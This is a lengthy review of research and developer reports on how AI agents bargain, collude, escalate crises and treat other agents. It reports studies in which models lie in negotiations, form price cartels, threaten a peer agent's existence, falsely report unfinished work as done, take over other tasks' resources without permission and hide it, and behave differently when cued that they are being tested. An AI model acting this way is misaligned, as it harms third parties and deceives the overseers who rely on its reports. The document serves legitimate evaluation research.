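Google showed Argon agents working together at launch. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new AI model* describes a demonstration in which a team of agents found and applied ways to save memory across Google's data centres. The changes freed more than 300 tebibytes, and Google estimates total savings of between 500 tebibytes and one pebibyte. This is a real job with a measurable result, but the article gives no figure for a single agent doing the same work, so the benefit of using a team is unknown. The demonstration is rated "mentioned" as a measure of team performance. The article also lists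 scores on coding, finance and legal benchmarks. The legal benchmark covers research and drafting, which don't require dealing with the other side.

### Google's research on cooperation

Some Google DeepMind researchers helped to write the report by Hammond and colleagues, but it has had no visible effect on the risk categories in Gemini's reports. The AI Agent Index, an independent survey, lists the risks that Google evaluated for Gemini 2.5 Pro as breaches of usage policy, weapons, cyber misuse, autonomy and deceptive alignment. The November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro covers four domains and exploratory work on misalignment, none of which concerns conduct between agents. Argon's frontier safety chapter follows the same framework in more detail.

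A loss-of-control threat model could draw on this research without having a heading for it. But if Google had organised its tests around the distinction between conflict and collusion, that distinction would probably appear among its risk categories.

Google can report in detail on a danger it has chosen to track, as it does for its cyber tests. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of how fully developers report such tests, describes a Google assessment with hacking challenges at undergraduate, graduate and professional level. Eight further challenges measured four skills, including reconnaissance and tool development. The model reached neither of the two danger levels but crossed an early-warning threshold for one of them. The Future of Life Institute checks whether a developer describes the test environment, gives baselines and reports numbers.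 xAI's team scores partly meet that standard. xAI gives numbers and, in some cases, an older model for comparison, but says almost nothing about the team itself.

### Shanghai AI Lab's test of fraud by groups

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) treats collusion as one of seven main risks, along with cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. It covers 18 models available by 10 July 2025, none of them made by the lab. Thirteen have open weights, which anyone can download and run: six from Alibaba, four from Meta, two from DeepSeek and one from Mistral. The other five are closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

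The collusion test, "Multi-agent Fraud in Social Systems", has several agents work together to get money or sensitive information from their targets illegally, using deception such as impersonation. This is collusion in the same sense as a price cartel, because the victims are outside the group. But unlike the rival sellers in a cartel, the members of a fraud ring may share one aim, in which case the test would measure teamwork combined with willingness to commit a crime.

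The meaning of the score also depends on whether testers told the agents to commit fraud. If they did, the score is close to a measure of misuse, like the fraud tasks that xAI gave a single Grok agent in AgentHarm. If the agents turned to fraud without instruction, the score reflects a propensity, as the cartels in the vending Arena did. Training a model to refuse harmful requests helps in the first case, but the second would need a different remedy because nobody requested the fraud.

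For the other six risks, Shanghai AI Lab places each model in a zone. Green means routine deployment is acceptable, yellow calls for stronger safeguards, and red means suspending development or deployment. Collusion has no zone because Shanghai AI Lab classifies it as a systemic risk, which can't be assessed from the relationship between a model's capability and risk alone. There is a good argument for this, since the same model could be harmless on one platform and dangerous on another. For example, the harm from a hundred fraudulent accounts depends on how many of them a platform admits, how quickly it removes them and whether users trust accounts that vouch for one another.

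A bad collusion result therefore has no defined consequence. The abstract is also misleading, because it lists collusion among the seven risks and then states that all recent frontier models are in the green and yellow zones, without crossing red lines. That statement can apply only to the other six risks.

Shanghai AI Lab reports that safety scores for cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion gradually declined in newly released models. This is consistent with what Hammond and colleagues expect, that collusion may get worse as models become more capable. It is far from proof, because newer models also differ from older ones in size, developer and training, and a stronger model may just be better at carrying out whatever scheme the test sets up.

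This is not a model report like the cards, because the developers of the 18 models didn't publish it. It is still the clearest sign in these documents that a laboratory can list collusion as a frontier risk and test for it across the industry. Neither xAI's card nor Google's framework has a category for collusion.

### Short cards and open weights

The table gives the closest thing to a multi-agent measure in each case.

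| Source | Date | Closest result | Kind of measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sherwood News on Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | $5,478 on Vending-Bench 2 | Bargaining, as a performance score |
| Google DeepMind, safety report on Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | No risk domain about conduct between agents | None |
| The Indian Express on Argon's launch | September 2026 | Data-centre memory freed by a team | Team performance, without a comparison |
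| Google DeepMind, safety report on Argon | October 2026 | New alignment assessment | Not settled by the headings |
| xAI, Grok 4.20 card | April 2026 | Six safety scores for the team, 8% in MakeMeSay | Team safety, manipulation |
| Shanghai AI Lab, 18 models | July 2025 | Declining safety scores for group fraud | Collusion |

For Meta, this comparison relies on an older model, Llama 4. Fortune reported in 2025 that Llama 4's model card was about as short as Google's for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and that safety experts criticised both. Neither the card nor the criticism shows how Meta tested its newer Muse Spark.

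If a short model card doesn't mention a test, that is only weak evidence that the developer didn't run it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a developer ran a bargaining test, and that it would include the result in a 200-page report 80% of the time but in an eight-page card only 20% of the time. If the result is missing, the chance that the developer ran the test falls to about 17% for the long report but only to 44% for the short card. These probabilities are invented, but any plausible ones would lead to the same conclusion. xAI clearly has results that its card omits, because it reports that outside evaluators audited an early version of the model for deception and scheming but doesn't include their findings.

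Google responded to the criticism in 2025 by saying it would publish a fuller safety report once per model family. An AI governance expert quoted by Fortune worried that fine-tuned versions, which can behave very differently from the base model, would then not get separate results. In OpenAI's tests, the cheaper GPT-6 Sol sometimes followed improper instructions on the planted message board while the flagship Astra never did, so the worry applies to conduct between agents too. Cheap models are likely to do much of the work in large groups of agents, so testing only the flagship could miss the behaviour that matters most.

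The available evidence on the developers of open-weight models comes from outsiders and is uneven. Shanghai AI Lab's list includes DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral but not Moonshot, Zhipu or Xiaomi, though Moonshot's Kimi K3 competed in the vending Arena. This evidence doesn't show what the six companies put in their own reports, so the labels "reported" and "not found" don't apply to them. If any of them publishes a score for a swarm of agents, it will measure team performance and will need a single-agent comparison like the one Anthropic gives for BrowseComp.

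Developers' reports on open-weight models matter less in one respect, because outsiders can examine the models directly. Any capable research group could let several copies of an open-weight model compete in a simulated market, suppress their suspicion that the customers are imaginary, and see whether they still form cartels, an experiment that Andon Labs can't run on Claude.

Open weights also limit what a developer's own tests can establish, because anyone who downloads the model can retrain it. A shop owner might retrain it to be a ruthless buying agent. A good score for keeping agreements would then apply to the model as released, but not necessarily to the shop owner's agent.

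## Bargaining and crisis tests run outside the developers

Anyone who can pay for access to a released model can test it, even if the developer keeps the weights private. In 2026, university groups, think tanks and independent researchers used that access to study how models bargain, cooperate and escalate. Many of these models belong to families that the developers' reports describe, so the results show some of what those reports leave out.

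### Larger gains, less evenly shared

In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (International Conference on Machine Learning, ICML, 2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran more than 5,000 negotiations with more than 30 models. The models played three games: dividing a set of items, bargaining over a treaty, and choosing projects to fund from a shared budget. The researchers varied how strongly the agents' interests clashed, how many agents took part (up to ten) and how capable each agent was. They measured capability by a model's rating on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers, and separately by how many tokens the model could use for reasoning.

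Stronger agents reached agreements with a larger total value, but they also took more from weaker opponents. In an invented example, two weak agents might create a gain of 80 and split it evenly. If a stronger agent replaced one of them, the total might rise to 100 but split 65 to 35, leaving the weaker agent 5 worse off. Zhang and colleagues conclude that choosing a more capable agent doesn't guarantee that somebody gains and nobody loses. They find that play turns from fair to exploitative within the range of current frontier models. Treaty bargaining was most robust when opponents were unequal, and extra reasoning tokens did not reliably help.

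If a model report gave only the total gain, each new model would look like an improvement for everybody. The developer would also have to report each side's share and test the model against weaker opponents as well as copies of itself.

In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) compared models with people on cases from an MBA negotiation course. Two parties exchange messages for up to six rounds about terms such as price, salary and start date. Each has private preferences and a fallback if the talks fail. In one job-offer case, the parties care about different terms, so both can gain by trading one for another. There, 23 pairs of students averaged 0.874 on a normalised score of joint gain, two copies of GPT-5 averaged 0.960, and two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.800. The researchers then added software that prompts the model to keep track of the other side's preferences and plan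 each round. Opus 4.5 rose to 0.903 and no model remained significantly worse than the students, so a bargaining score partly reflects the software around the model.

They also measured how often each model lied. The rate was about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but in the single digits or low teens for xAI's models. Gemini 3 Pro and xAI's Grok 4 beat the students on joint gain, so a good result does not require frequent lying.

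Zhu and colleagues call GPT-5's negotiating "AGI-level", a strong claim to base on a few classroom cases at one business school. The students were not weak opponents, since they had a semester's training and some were coached just before the exercise. But each case lasted six rounds and had a fixed scoring rule, and nobody faced the same counterpart twice.

### Do stronger models cooperate less?

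*GT-HarmBench* (2026) covers dilemmas with much higher stakes. The researchers took 2,009 risk scenarios from a database at MIT, including an arms race in autonomous weapons, and turned each into one of six simple two-player games. Each of fifteen models played against a copy of itself without talking first. The pairs reached the outcome with the highest total benefit 62% of the time, compared with 25% for random play. In scenarios built on the Prisoner's Dilemma, both copies cooperated 44% of the time. In Chicken, where the players crash if neither gives way, they reached the best joint outcome 80% of the time.

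The researchers call the 44% comparable to human behaviour, since people cooperate in 40% to 60% of such games. That comparison may understate how cooperative the models are, because the 44% is the share of games in which both players cooperated, whereas studies of people usually report the share of individual choices that were cooperative. If two people each cooperate 60% of the time, independently, both will cooperate in only 36% of games.

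*CoopEval* (2026), another ICML paper, reports a much lower figure. Six models played one another in mixed-motive games, making more than 50,000 decisions. They averaged 0.072 across four social dilemmas, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, on a scale where 0 means that everybody defects and 1 means full cooperation. *GT-HarmBench* mostly uses stories, and it reports that showing the payoffs as numbers made the best joint outcome 4.1 points less likely. An effect of that size would explain only a small part of the gap, so other differences in models, prompts and scoring must matter more.

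*CoopEval* compares ways of changing the rules to make cooperation worthwhile. *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, by Tewolde, one of the *CoopEval* researchers, gives the average score under each change.

| Rule added to the game | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.072 |
| Reputation, with a longer history of past partners | 0.227 |
| Reputation, with the other player's own record | 0.321 |
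| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.587 |
| A mediator that can choose for the players | 0.695 |
| Contracts with payments between players | 0.801 |

The two-seller game shows why contracts work. Suppose A and B agree that if only one of them cuts its price, it pays the other 5. If B holds its price, A now earns 9 by cutting and 10 by holding. If B cuts, A earns 6 by cutting and 8 by holding. Holding is better for A in both cases, and likewise for B, so a model that maximises only its own earnings will hold its price. The same contract would make a price cartel stable, at the customers' expense. Tewolde recognises this problem and says that evaluations need to establish who benefits and who loses. He also proposes "mechanism cards", modelled on AI companies' published cards, to document what each set of rules achieved and how it failed.

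Several researchers have suggested that more capable models cooperate less. Tewolde credits Li and Shirado (2025) with observing that models optimised for stronger reasoning cooperate less in social dilemmas. *CoopEval* itself is weaker evidence for this, because recent models defected with or without reasoning switched on. GPT-4o was the only model that sometimes cooperated without any added rule, and it is an older model, as the claim would predict. In *GT-HarmBench*, general capability was not consistently associated with better or worse joint outcomes.

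Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tried to distinguish unwillingness to cooperate from inability. Ten copies of a model each held different pieces of information and needed pieces from the others to finish their tasks. Sending a piece carried no penalty, and the instructions told every agent to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 completed 17% of the tasks possible with perfect play, the smaller o3-mini 50%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 79%.

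The researchers then automated one half of the exchange at a time. When the system granted every request automatically, o3 reached 95%, so it could ask for information and finish tasks. When the system made all the requests and o3 only had to answer them, o3 reached 15%. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3 withheld information even though it had nothing to gain.

This suggests that a stronger model will not always do better on teamwork. A team benchmark would give o3 a low score without showing whether the agents were unable or unwilling to share.

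The o3-mini results fit the method less well. When the agents made their own requests, o3-mini answered 95% of them and finished half the possible tasks, but its score fell to 17% when the system made the requests. Its high answer rate suggests that it was willing to help. Perhaps the automatic requests overwhelmed it, in which case this part of the test measures both a model's willingness to help and its ability to handle many messages.

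The finding that capability does not predict cooperation is based on a correlation of 0.16 across eight models. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so a strong relationship in either direction is still possible. Stronger reasoning may well make a model better at spotting that defection yields a higher payoff in a one-off game, but the results so far don't support a general rule that capability makes models less cooperative.

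### Nuclear crises

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had five models act for simulated states, and all five escalated. The models chose among actions ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones and that nuclear attacks were rare. The rates are weak evidence about the models on sale now, because the study used older ones such as GPT-4 and Claude 2.

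Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a similar test with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match that intention. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

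Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Claude never started an all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose one once, and GPT-5.2 ended up in two because the simulation sometimes replaces a chosen action with a more extreme one, to represent accidents. No model chose any of the eight options that were concessions.

Each of these rates is based on 14 appearances, counting both sides when a model played itself. If Claude and GPT-5.2 were equally inclined to use the weapons, a gap at least as large as the one between Claude's 12 out of 14 and GPT-5.2's 9 out of 14 would occur about four times in ten (by Fisher's exact test). The difference between GPT-5.2's appearances with and without a deadline is much clearer. It used tactical weapons in all eight with a deadline and in one of six without. Payne warns that the deadlines belong to particular scenarios,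 so other features of those scenarios may have contributed.

Accounts of the study often lead with its 95% figure. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) describes the figure as threats of nuclear strikes. In the paper, it is the share of games in which both sides used nuclear signalling, which includes putting forces on alert and making demonstrations. A reader who took it as the rate of nuclear use would badly misjudge the models.

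*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler test on a far larger scale. Researchers from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the data company Scale AI wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, varied which country was making the decision, and asked eight models each question five times, which gave about 380,000 answers. In a crisis, a model could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force.

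The share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or use ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 to 23% for Zhipu's GLM-4.7. Every model recommended actual use in fewer than 2% of answers. The models gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of the crisis questions. On 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A developer that asked each question once could therefore publish a very different answer from the one a second run would give.

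The format also limits what the models can recommend. In arms control, a model had to either cooperate or refuse. When the researchers let models reject both options in a small sample, they did so in 14 of 24 answers, and each time proposed cooperating on conditions. Some of the refusals in the main results may therefore stand in for conditional offers that the format did not allow.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) gives a milder picture. It put six models through four simulations based on real crises and compared their choices with those of human players. The models chose much as people did in the opening rounds but diverged later. They mostly justified their decisions in terms of stability and coordination, with little adversarial reasoning. Payne's models played to defeat an opponent, which may partly explain the contrast. Models may also give cooperative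 reasons for aggressive moves, as when GPT-5.2 described a nuclear campaign as "strictly limited to military targets".

### Threats and takeovers at work

Many AI agents will depend on another agent that won't do what they need. Manager Coercion Bench, a 2026 test, simulates this in an ordinary office. The model under test needs a small piece of work from an agent called Atlas, which always politely declines. The model can write to Atlas again, report the job as done or report that it failed. The instructions don't ask it to apply pressure. The researchers score its messages on a nine-step scale that runs from rewording the request to threatening Atlas's existence.

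The researchers tested six models in 30 conversations each. The four from other developers (Grok 4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro) made existential threats in 89 of 120 conversations. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 1 of 60. The gap is too large to be chance, but temperament is not the only possible explanation. Atlas ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, so the Anthropic models were dealing with another Claude model, and some Claude models have graded work more generously when told that Claude produced it. The researchers varied whether Atlas came from the same family as the tested model, but only for Grok and Gemini, so the results don't show how Claude would treat an agent from another developer.

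Whether Grok and Gemini lied depended heavily on whether they could report failure. Without that option, each falsely claimed in at least 20 of 30 conversations that the work was finished. With it, Grok never lied and Gemini lied once. Being able to report failure did not stop the threats, however.

*ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests what an agent does when a resource it needs is already taken. In one case, an agent has to book a meeting room for eight people, but another team has reserved the only suitable one. In another, a running program is using the graphics processor that the agent needs. The agent can cancel the booking or stop the program, but nobody has given it permission. Xie and colleagues built 268 such cases and ran 17 models through three harnesses.

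In 44.5% of runs, the agent finished its own job and left the other job broken. Agents explicitly recognised the conflict in 65% of runs, and in 69% of those they interfered anyway. In 32% of the successful takeovers that the researchers checked for disclosure, the agent reported success without mentioning the conflict or the interference. Asking the agent to avoid affecting existing work lowered the takeover rate only to about 38%.

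This is the closest of these tests to a dispute that a business might have, since the milder options (waiting, looking for another way, asking the user) are always available. However, the other task can't object, offer to share or retaliate, so the benchmark measures how readily an agent takes what it wants, but not what happens when two agents want the same thing. Xie and colleagues describe the benchmark as a stress test that doesn't estimate how often agents behave this way in real systems.

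### How much a published score could tell a reader

Models differ a great deal on some of these tests. A score would be useful to a buyer if the gap between models were larger than the changes caused by rewording the test. The table compares the two.

| Test and measure | Range across models | Change when the circumstances change |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues: nuclear threat or use recommended | 8% to 23% | 10% advising the United States, 31% advising North Korea |
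| Payne: tactical nuclear use | 64% to 86% of games | GPT-5.2: 17% without a deadline, 100% with one |
| Manager Coercion Bench: existential threats | 2% for Anthropic's two models, 74% for the other four | Other four, with the ladder hidden: 45% as a peer, 69% as a manager |
| Xie and colleagues: takeover of another task | 25% to 61% | All models: 44% by default, 38% when asked to protect other work |

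In the two workplace tests, the gap between the best and worst models is much larger than the effect of changing the wording, so a published score would help somebody choose between them. In the two nuclear tests, the circumstances matter at least as much as the model. A single "escalation" score for those tests would be of little use unless the developer also published the range across scenarios and repeated runs.

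The workplace scores also depend on the harness. DeepSeek V4 Flash broke the other task in 55% of runs in OpenAI's Codex, 47% in Anthropic's Claude Code and 46% in OpenCode. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate, 25%, but ran only in Claude Code, so Xie and colleagues' results don't show how it would behave in other harnesses.

Good conduct in one test often doesn't carry over to another. Opus 4.8 was one of two models that almost never threatened Atlas, but in the vending Arena it frequently threatened rival sellers with a price war. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended using nuclear weapons, but it refused arms-control cooperation more often than five of the other seven models. xAI's models had the lowest lie rates in negotiation, but when Grok 4.3 had no way to report failure, it readily claimed to have finished work that it hadn't. A general "cooperativeness" score would hide these differences.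 Developers would do better to publish separate results for a few common situations, such as competing with a rival, dealing with a supplier, working with an unhelpful colleague and sharing a resource.

A model's knowledge that it is being tested could distort all of these scores. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they would be to start a war. The question described the chance of success, domestic support, civilian and military deaths, and economic cost, each as high or low. Half the trials began with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values". With that sentence, average willingness fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and it fell for all 20 models.

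The sentence also changed which factors most affected the models' answers. The chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian deaths had the largest effect on 12 when it was included, mainly because success and domestic support lost influence. The evidence that civilian deaths gained influence was weak.

The drop ranged from 5 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which fell from 26.8 to almost 0. If Google published only the second figure, the model would appear never to favour war. Few testers would state their purpose so bluntly, and Chupilkin did not test subtler hints. But models often recognise a test without being told, and developers run their tests of conduct as part of alignment assessments. Chupilkin recommends running the tests with and without the cue and publishing both results.

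The language of the prompt can have a similar effect. Jensen and colleagues cite *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which reports that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Jensen and colleagues tested only in English, so their rates may not hold for users of other languages.

### Escalation in the developers' own reports

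Crisis escalation is the only one of the five kinds of measure for which no result has turned up in any developer's report. The cards for GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.20 don't mention it, and none of the 57 dimensions in Anthropic's audit of Opus 5 scores how the model responds when another agent threatens it or breaks an agreement. The headings of Google's Argon safety report don't show whether the report covers it. The closest result is xAI's measurement of how often a model acts unprompted against an unethical operator, which involves no second agent. Developers may have run crisis tests without publishing them.

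The developers' reports also make little visible use of outside work on bargaining and cooperation. None of it appears in the Astra card's reference list, although Rivera and colleagues had published more than two years earlier, and *PieArena*, *GT-HarmBench* and Payne's paper had been out for about six months. Developers do use outside tests for other dangers. xAI's card includes MakeMeSay, AgentHarm and AgentDojo, none of which tests bargaining between agents. Anthropic has borrowed the most from outside work on interactions between agents. It uses Andon Labs' market simulation and credits Oesterheld and colleagues for its measure of causal decision theory.

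Outside researchers use the developers' work more than the developers use theirs. *CoopEval*, for example, cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Funding and people also link the two groups. The funders of *GT-HarmBench* include the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded. Black, who helped run the experiment on withheld information, works at the UK AI Security Institute.

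Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark discussed Payne's war games in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), within a week of the paper's date. He wrote that the models used nuclear weapons more often and earlier than humans in the same scenarios, but Payne's games had only model players, and he compared them with history. So at least one senior person at Anthropic knew of the escalation research by February, before the company released Opus 4.8, Fable 5 or Opus 5.

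A developer could include an escalation result in its next model report without designing a test from scratch. Jensen and colleagues have released their scenarios, prompts and answers, so running the same questions on a new model would let readers compare it directly with eight others. Payne has also put the code for his crisis game online.

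## Why the measures are often missing

Developers' reports cover teamwork between copies of one model and, since September, unwanted contact between agents, but they contain very little about how a model treats an agent that works for somebody else. Six explanations seem plausible. Developers may test only for the dangers that are decisive under their safety frameworks and the law. They may not know what a good score would be, or they may doubt that the tests predict anything. Their products may still assume one user and one agent. They may run short of time and money before a launch, or they may have results they prefer not to publish. Each explanation would lead to a different pattern in which tests appear and when.

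### The dangers that frameworks name

Developers test first for the dangers named in their safety frameworks. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect 16 days before the Opus 5 card came out sets four thresholds. Two concern models that could help people produce known or new chemical or biological weapons. The third concerns misaligned systems that people rely on so heavily that sabotage could make a later catastrophe much more likely. The fourth concerns models that could automate the work of top research teams.

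None of the four thresholds covers how a model treats another agent. If two AI advisers talked their governments into a war, the result could meet Anthropic's definition of catastrophe, which includes the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". But each adviser could be loyal to its government, of no use to a weapons maker and incapable of research, so neither would cross a threshold. The policy does deal with propensities, but mainly those towards people. To show that a misaligned model won't commit sabotage, Anthropic recommends evidence that models lack the propensity to "deceive, manipulate, or sabotage users".

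The other frameworks are similar. In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, which Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) dates to April 2025, OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. Judging by the chapters of the Argon safety report, Google's framework covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

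If frameworks determine what gets tested, a laboratory whose framework names collusion should test for it. Shanghai AI Lab's framework names collusion, and the lab ran the group-fraud test on 18 models. This fits the explanation, though one case can't prove much.

The lack of a framework requirement doesn't fully explain why so few developers run bargaining tests, because developers test many things that no framework requires. Anthropic's audit scores models for warmth and fun, and OpenAI's Astra card includes a health benchmark. Most of the optional tests in these reports concern how a model serves the person using it.

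The companies' priorities also match those of many outside experts. More than 100 experts gave guidance on the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Its chapter on risks has several headings, including cyberattacks, reliability, loss of control and effects on jobs, but none for conduct between agents, though the section on reliability may touch on it. The report counts 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025 and describes most risk management as voluntary.

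### Collusion in the European code

The EU's AI Act obliges providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and a code of practice explains how they can do so. Signing the code is voluntary, but CSET describes a strong incentive to sign, because regulators will presume that a provider that adheres to it complies with the law. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Mistral among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list.

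The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) includes "colluding" with other AI systems and "mis-coordination or conflict" with them in its list of model propensities. Hammond and colleagues had described the same three kinds of failure about five months earlier. The chapter also lists interactions with other AI systems among the circumstances that can add to risk.

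However, both lists are of possible *sources* of systemic risk, which a provider considers when it decides which risks its model poses. A provider has to assess four risks in every case:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

Collusion and conflict are not among the four systemic risks. A provider would have to assess either one only if it contributed to one of those four, or if the provider concluded that it created a further systemic risk.

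Price-fixing shows how that second judgement can decide whether a developer has to test for a risk. Suppose a developer considers the risk that shops across Europe use its model to set prices and that the agents form cartels. The Code gives economic security as an example of what might be at stake, so the risk belongs on the initial list. It would also affect the EU market and could spread at scale, because thousands of shops might use the same model. But a systemic risk must also be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Much simpler pricing software raised margins at German petrol stations, so a developer could reasonably argue that cartels fail this condition. A critic could answer that the vending Arena's agents negotiated their cartels in writing, threatened defectors and made excuses, which petrol-station software can't do. If the developer concludes that cartels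 fail the condition, the Code doesn't require it to test for them.

Collusion among agents that are escaping human oversight fits the Code more easily, because it contributes to loss of control. OpenAI's message-board test and Anthropic's score for helping another instance copy its weights would both fit under that heading. A ruinous dispute between two agents that each obey their owners involves no loss of control in the Code's sense, since each owner can still direct, modify or shut down its own agent. The Code's wording therefore gives developers more reason to test for collusion against principals than for conflict between principals, and their reports have the same emphasis.

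The Code probably did not cause the tilt. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the developers' frameworks as a foundation for the EU's AI Act and for frontier AI laws in California and New York. The laws therefore resemble the frameworks partly because lawmakers borrowed from the companies.

### California's billion-dollar threshold

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, is narrower. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, the law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, crime that an AI commits autonomously, or loss of control.

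A cartel of AI agents would rarely qualify, even if a court counted overcharging as damage. In one Arena run, Opus 4.8 raised its core drinks prices by about 34%. At that rate, customers would overpay by $1 billion only after buying goods that previously cost about $2.9 billion. Thousands of small overcharges would also be hard to call a single incident. A military crisis could easily cause enough harm, but two obedient agents advising human leaders would not clearly be committing a crime or escaping control.

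Large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, including the results and the role of any third parties. They can do this in a system card, according to the law firm Goodwin's briefing *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). This gives the weapons and cyber chapters a legal function that a bargaining test lacks. Anthropic writes in its policy that it prefers to handle legal duties beyond the policy in separate documents.

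### Loyalty and the right score

As the two-seller example showed, you can't tell from a cooperation rate alone whether an agent behaved well, so it's hard for a developer to say what a good score would be. If this uncertainty holds developers back, we would expect them to report conduct between agents mainly where zero is clearly the best score. OpenAI's contact tests fit that prediction, because the user has asked for no contact and nobody wants the model to obey improper instructions from a stranger.

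Researchers haven't settled the question either. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Elena Tilli lists 27 properties that could affect how agents treat one another, including altruism, spite, trustworthiness and skill at making threats. She doesn't say which are desirable, because that depends on the agent's other properties and where it is deployed.

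But much conduct can be judged right or wrong. The EU Code includes "lawlessness" among its propensities and defines it as acting without reasonable regard to the legal duties of "similarly situated persons". This suggests asking what the law would allow a human employee to do. A sales representative may keep her employer's lowest price secret, bargain hard and walk away from a bad offer. She may not fix prices with a competitor, and in many places she risks a claim for misrepresentation if she invents a rival bid. Most of the misconduct in the vending simulation would fail that standard, whatever the agent's instructions.

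No single percentage could show that a model handles harder cases well. Suppose a large retailer's agent tells a small supplier's agent that it will cancel every order unless the price falls by 10%. If the supplier's agent gives in, the supplier loses money and the retailer learns that threats work. If it refuses, both sides may lose a profitable contract. An adviser in a military crisis faces a similar choice between backing down and holding firm.

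Developers nevertheless publish some results for which there is no agreed right score. Anthropic measures how closely a model follows causal decision theory, although people disagree about whether a model should follow it. xAI reports how often Grok acts on its own initiative against an unethical operator, and some readers would like that number to be higher. Either company could likewise publish how often its model gives in to a threat, without judging what the rate should be.

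### Against another round of the Prisoner's Dilemma

Many games used in cooperation research may poorly predict how agents behave at work. Tilli, who works in the field as an associate director at the foundation, gives several reasons for this in a post that opens by calling another round of the Prisoner's Dilemma "unlikely to be helpful".

Simple games are easy to interpret but differ from real interactions. More complicated games are harder to interpret, because a model that does badly may be uncooperative or may just have reasoned poorly. Current models also react strongly to framing that shouldn't matter, and their training data probably includes the classic games. A model can even look cooperative because it is too poor at strategy to notice what it could gain by cheating, which might be falsely reassuring. Artificial games are also easy to recognise as tests.

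The evidence from 2026 supports some of these objections better than others. Chupilkin's one-sentence cue about alignment testing changed the answers of all 20 models, so sensitivity to wording and awareness of testing are serious problems. The objection about weak strategy is now less convincing, because a model that drives a competitor into dependence on its supplies, or signs truces and breaks them for profit, is competent enough for its conduct to be informative. The risk of false reassurance remains for models with uneven skills, such as Opus 4.8, which behaved better but bargained poorly.

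Tilli proposes measuring the properties that produce good or bad outcomes rather than scoring whole scenarios. This requires establishing whether a property changes what happens when agents interact, and measuring how strongly a given model has it. As an example of the first, she cites the finding by Piatti and colleagues that agents use a shared resource more sustainably when they ask themselves what would happen if everybody did the same. Testers can do the second with many short, varied tasks.

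Keeping promises is a good candidate for measurement. A tester might write 200 small tasks in which an agent makes a commitment and then gets a reason to break it. In one, it reserves a delivery slot for a customer and a second customer offers more. In another, it agrees to keep a colleague's plan confidential and later learns that its own user would benefit from knowing. The tester varies the gain from breaking the promise and records how often the model keeps it. Suppose a model keeps 95% of its promises when breaking them would gain its principal $10, and 40% when the gain is $1,000. A customer would learn more from those two numbers than from one cooperation rate in a single game. Separate experiments would then put reliable and unreliable agents together in a simulated market or fishery to test whether reliability improves the outcome.

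Several of Tilli's properties already have a rough measurement.

| Property | Closest existing measurement | Who published it |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | Truces broken in the vending Arena | Andon Labs |
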